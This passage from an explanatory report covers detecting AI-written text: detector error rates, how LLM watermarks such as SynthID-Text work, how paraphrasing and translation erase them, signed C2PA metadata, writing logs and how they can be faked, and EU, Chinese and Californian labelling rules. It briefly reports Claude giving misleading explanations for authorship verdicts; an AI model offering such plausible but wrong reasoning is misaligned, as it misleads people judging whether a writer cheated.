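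This statement gives the detector's version, the reference population and the length, so someone else could repeat the test. The intervals show how much each rate depends on a handful of essays. If the student says they translated the essay, the relevant rate is 1%, 25 times the rate for ordinary essays.

The statement means that unaided writing in English is unlikely to produce the score, and that translation is also unlikely to, though somewhat less so. It doesn't completely rule out either, and it doesn't cover polishing, which nobody tested. Shortening it to "99.96% certain to be AI" would be wrong, because that figure would also depend on how common LLM essays are, as in the earlier calculations with Bayes' theorem. Schnell adds that complete certainty would require a text that no human could have written.

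Readers who ask an LLM for a verdict also need its error rate on comparable texts, even when it gives a plausible explanation. In 2026, for example, the literary magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story it had published. Desai and colleagues found that the latest LLMs are about as accurate as Pangram and can explain their verdicts, but the explanations can mislead. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it was older than LLMs. When it used this argument on texts that an LLM had worded from a person's ideas, its accuracy at recognizing the wording as AI-written fell from 80% to 35%.

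If no such rate exists for a likely pipeline, the checker should call the result inconclusive for that pipeline, even if the detector gives its highest possible score.

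## Watermarks, labels and writing records as proof of origin

A text's wording often doesn't show where it came from, but evidence recorded during the writing can narrow it down. An LLM company can build a statistical pattern into its model's word choices, software can attach a signed statement to a file, and a word processor can log every edit. These methods work only if someone set them up beforehand. Dated archives, like those behind the Kazakh web pages, also help, but they can rule out AI writing only for texts older than ChatGPT.

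### How a watermark gets into a text

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the easiest text watermark to understand, the favoured-word-list method. It works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that an LLM picks one at a time. Before each pick, a program uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into favoured tokens and the rest. It then raises the scores of the favoured tokens by a fixed amount, δ, and the model picks as usual.

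Suppose that after "The soup was" the model gives "hot" a probability of 40%, "salty" 35% and "thin" 25%, and that the key favours "salty" and "thin" at this point. With δ = 2, the program multiplies the weight of each favoured word by e², about 7.4. After rescaling, "hot" has a probability of 8%, "salty" 54% and "thin" 38%. All three words suit the sentence, so a reader would not notice the change. If "hot" had started at 99%, its probability would still be about 93% after rescaling, so predictable passages carry little of the signal.

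Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count how many tokens in a text are favoured. If the lists cover a share γ of the vocabulary, a text of T tokens that nobody watermarked should contain about γT favoured ones. The test statistic measures how far the real count, |s|_G, lies above that:

$$z = \frac{|s|_G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

A common threshold is z > 4, which gives a false positive rate (FPR) of about three in 100,000. The texts below are invented and use γ = 0.5.

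| Text | Tokens | Favoured tokens | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 200 | 104 | 0.6 | No watermark found |
| Watermarked LLM text | 200 | 144 | 6.2 | Watermarked |
| A short extract from it | 50 | 36 | 3.1 | No watermark found |
| The whole text, after heavy rewriting | 200 | 122 | 3.1 | No watermark found |
| A longer text, rewritten as heavily | 400 | 244 | 4.4 | Watermarked |

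The method has a great advantage over ordinary detectors because it ignores how predictable or formal the wording is. *BiMark* (2025) explains that the lists are random, so the favoured share of any unmarked text settles near γ. That should hold for second-language essays, spun papers, bad scans and the Declaration of Independence alike.

A phrase that recurs many times can still raise the count in human-written text if its tokens happen to be favoured. In a 200-token text with otherwise average counts, one favoured pair of words repeated 30 times would raise z from 0 to about 2.1. A person who quotes a long passage of watermarked LLM text will also get a positive result, which is correct for that passage.

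### SynthID-Text and its deployment

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, spreads its signal differently, through a knockout tournament between tokens described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). The model draws several candidates for the next token at their ordinary probabilities. In each round, every remaining candidate gets a pseudorandom score based on a secret key and the few preceding tokens, and the higher-scoring candidate in each match advances. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

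In a one-round tournament between two different candidates, each equally likely to score 0 or 1, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0. The winner therefore scores 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for an unmarked token. The detector recomputes the scores with the key and averages them over the text. Because the scores are random, no word gains an advantage on average across many contexts. SynthID-Text also stops marking when a short sequence of tokens recurs, which reduces the problem of repeated phrases.

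SynthID-Text has two modes, according to Nature Asia. One gives up a little quality for a stronger signal, and the other preserves quality. In tests on several openly available models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than earlier watermarks. The researchers also compared about 20 million responses from live conversations with Gemini, Google's LLM, and found no loss of quality in the second mode. This trial did not measure how often the detector would find the watermark in an essay that someone had edited.

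Three of the largest LLM companies now watermark some of their text. Google has built SynthID into the systems that run Gemini (InfoQ, 2026). In August, Euronews' *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026) reported that Anthropic chose to mark Claude's text worldwide. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) adds that Claude models released after August 2 carry a version of SynthID-Text, and that by November 8 Anthropic had also listed two older models as marked. OpenAI uses its own system, textGrain, for eligible users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the European Union, and companies that build on its models can opt in anywhere (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, 2026).

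### How much signal survives

Rewriting replaces marked tokens with unmarked ones, and translation replaces nearly all of them. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) measured how paraphrasing affects detection of SynthID and the favoured-word-list method. Its SynthID detector recognised only 59 of the watermarked texts (20%) before paraphrasing, which erased the signal in 58 of them. For the favoured-word-list method, the detection rate fell from 30% to zero. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which SynthID's true positive rate was 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

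The settings probably explain much of the large gap between those two SynthID results. The 2026 paper used a public research toolkit, and a detector that misses 80% of intact watermarked texts is badly set up or working with very weak signals. Google's own detector may do much better. But the same setup also flagged 5.4% of texts without a watermark, far above the theoretical rate. If LLMs wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and watermarked all 100, it would catch 20 and wrongly flag about 49 of the other 900, so 71% of its positive results would be wrong. A low FPR therefore depends on careful calibration, and anyone who relies on a positive result should ask for the detector's measured rate.

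OpenAI's own tests show that editing can weaken its watermark, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that its own watermark, SynthID, "isn't a silver bullet". *VOW* (2026) tests another watermark against synonym swaps and LLM paraphrases, and limits that watermark's use as evidence to relatively intact text.

### What a watermark result proves

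A sound positive watermark result shows that a model using a particular key generated much of the wording, but not who used the model or why. InfoQ reports that the watermark introduced in August 2026 encodes neither the customer's identity nor the prompt.

A watermark also doesn't show who had the ideas. If a student drafts an essay in Latvian and asks a watermarked LLM to translate it into English, the LLM chooses the English tokens. The translation therefore carries the same signal as an essay the LLM invented, unless the company switches the watermark off for translations. A translation from an older program carries no such signal, so the result could depend on which translator the student used.

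A watermark can be checked only if the LLM's maker marks the text, keeps the key, and runs the detector or lets others run it. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, researchers get access to the detector first. Desyatirikov had no access to Anthropic's detector and tried to find the watermark by asking Claude to write a number and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark should make Claude's preference for a fruit depend on the digits just before it.

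A published version of this test detected no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. With a redesigned test, the model's preference varied by 57 percentage points between numbers, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. However, Qwen3-8B, an unmarked open model, varied by 59 points in the same kind of test, so a large variation alone doesn't show that a model is watermarked. Fable had also refused many requests, at rates that differed between numbers, so Desyatirikov called the planned test inconclusive. When Anthropic later marked the two other models, one of them developed the same pattern, which supports the watermark as the explanation. An expert for an accused student would have even less evidence, because the student has one essay and the audit used thousands of responses.

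A negative result proves very little. The text may come from a person, an unwatermarked model, ChatGPT outside the EU, or a watermarked model whose output was too short or too heavily edited to keep the signal.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information that travels with a file without being part of its visible content. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for metadata that nobody can alter unnoticed. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the software that makes or edits a file records statements about it, such as which program created it, and combines them into a claim. It then signs the claim cryptographically with the signer's credential. The resulting package, called a manifest, also contains a fingerprint computed from the content, which no longer matches if someone later changes the text.

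According to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the current version of the standard allows a manifest for text to go in a web page's code or in a comment or header of a structured document. In plain text, the software writes it as a string of invisible characters.

Whether a manifest survives copying depends on where it is stored. Someone who copies the visible words of a web page leaves the manifest behind in the code. The invisible characters in a plain-text document are meant to survive copy and paste, so copying the whole document may keep the manifest valid. Copying only two paragraphs either misses the characters or includes them with a fingerprint that no longer matches the text. Scanning and retyping always remove the manifest, since both reproduce only what a reader can see.

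According to a document filed with the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for computer characters, C2PA's scheme uses valid invisible characters in a way the standard doesn't allow. Websites may strip these characters as junk. The characters could also confuse AI detectors, as other invisible characters did in Shill and Nandi's experiment, though the effect may be smaller because C2PA's manifests sit in one block instead of being scattered through the text.

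C2PA also allows software to store the manifest separately, in an online repository, and to add a trusted time-stamp as "proof of existence". An honest student who time-stamps a Latvian draft in March can prove that it existed before an English essay submitted in May. The stamp would not prove that the student wrote the draft, since an LLM can write Latvian too.

A valid manifest shows that a particular signer vouched for certain statements about the text and that the text has not changed since. Its value depends on how the signer knows the statements are true. A manifest signed by a word processor can show that the words were typed, but not that the person typing thought of them. Hardly any ordinary writing carries a manifest, so a missing one is not evidence of a text's origin.

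### Writing records

A writing record shows how a document grew. Google Docs keeps a version history with the time of each change and the account that made it, though it may merge older versions to save space. Browser extensions such as Draftback replay that history almost keystroke by keystroke. Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant, introduced Grammarly Authorship in 2024. Writers have to switch it on before they start, and it then sorts the text by how it entered the document, for instance by typing, by pasting or from an AI tool.

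Writing records are the most practical evidence for a student because only the writer and the software have to cooperate. But they show how text entered one document, not where the words came from. This limit matters most for people who write in a second language, because many of them do the real work outside that document.

| How the essay came about | What the log of the English document would show |
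|---|---|
| The student drafts it there in English | Hours of typing, pauses, deletions and rearranged paragraphs |
| The student drafts in Latvian elsewhere, runs it through a translation program and pastes the result | One large paste, perhaps with small corrections |
| An LLM writes it and the student pastes it | One large paste, perhaps with small corrections |
| The student writes by hand in Latvian and translates while typing | Fairly steady typing with few changes of plan |
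| An LLM writes it and the student retypes it from another screen | Fairly steady typing with few changes of plan |

The two honest ways of working with a Latvian draft leave the same traces as the two dishonest ones. A teacher who sees only the English log might think it confirms a detector's flag, although translation can explain both the log and the flag.

The log of the Latvian draft would help. If it records four evenings of writing and revision, and the pasted English closely matches a translation program's version of that draft, the student has a good explanation for both the paste and the flag. Translation programs change over time, so a later translation may not match exactly, and it also helps to save the program's output on the day. A handwritten draft has no log, but dated photographs, library notes and an ability to discuss the argument can partly replace one.

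Logs can also be faked. A person can retype finished text, and some programs feed it into a document at human speed, with pauses and corrections. Composing usually involves more revision than copying does, such as abandoned paragraphs or an introduction rewritten after the conclusion, and these changes are harder to imitate than typing speed. A log with a tutor's comments halfway through is harder still to fake, since it involves another person. Even so, no log is conclusive, because a careful cheat could produce a convincing one and a fluent writer who plans in their head may produce one that looks copied.

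A full writing record intrudes considerably on the writer's privacy. It contains every sentence they deleted, the hours they worked and their typing rhythm, which can hint at a disability or an illness. Once investigators start asking for proof, they may demand other private data, as Australian Catholic University did with search histories. It would be less intrusive to leave the log with the student, who could show it to a panel if accused and delete it after the marks were final.

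### Who has to mark what

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to give its output a detectable mark that software can read. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm COBALT dates the regulation that amended the Act's deadlines to July 27.

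The code of practice is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, signatories of the section on marking include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code requires a watermark in free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. The code asks for only one kind of mark in such text, on the grounds that free-form text can't carry metadata. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, so that people checking a text don't have to try each company's detector separately.

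The European Commission (2026) published guidelines in July on what the marking duty covers. Grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and AI translation are exempt. Summaries need a mark, and so does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. The duty doesn't cover source code or image captions. The law firm Covington reported that the Commission's May draft had required marks on AI translations.

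The exemption for translation agrees with the view that a translated essay is still its author's work. But companies can still choose to mark translations, and a watermark applied as the model picks tokens may well be on for every task. The line for editing is also hard to draw, and the abstracts that Gemini rewrote for Karr and colleagues could fall on either side of it.

Article 50 also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It does not require students to label their essays.

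China's rules go further for text. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued, took effect on September 1, 2025. They require AI services to add visible labels to generated text that could mislead the public, for example at its beginning or end, and hidden labels in file metadata. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The measures have no express exemption for translation or light editing.

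They also give online platforms a duty that could harm human writers. If a post has no hidden label and its author has not declared it AI-generated, but the platform detects other traces of AI, the platform must label it as suspected AI content. A platform that relies on an ordinary detector would publicly label human-written posts this way whenever the detector gave a false positive.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool and put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems create, but the act does not cover text. A 2025 amendment moved the act's start date to August 2, 2026.

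| Rule | Plain text | Translation | Light editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 marking duty | Covered; under the code, a watermark above 200 tokens | Exempt | Exempt if style, structure and meaning stay the same |
| China, labelling measures | Covered | No express exemption | No express exemption |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Identifying LLM text and clearing a writer

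Watermarks can identify some LLM text with few false alarms, but they do little to help someone who is wrongly accused. Consider a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays. LLMs wrote 100 of them, and 60 of those keep a watermark that a well-calibrated detector finds. Students wrote another 50 in a different language and had a watermarked LLM translate them, and the detector finds the watermark in those too. It flags no others.

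Of the 110 positive results, 50 (45%) would belong to students who developed their own arguments, although every result would be right about the wording. The 890 negative results would still include 40 LLM essays, so a negative result would lower the chance that an LLM wrote an essay from 10% to about 4.5%. That drop would give an investigator who already had grounds for suspicion little reason to change their mind.

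A long, messy history of drafts is strong evidence that a person did the work. Writing records seldom prove that a student cheated, though, since a large paste has innocent explanations. They are the only one of the three methods that a student can start using without waiting for an LLM company or a new file standard. Teachers can make this easier by telling students before an assignment which records would count, including drafts in other languages.

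Once most students keep logs, asking for them may also make a student without one look guilty, even if that student wrote on paper or in a program that saves no history. Where the university bears the burden of proof, as the Office of the Independent Adjudicator requires, a missing log should not count against the student.
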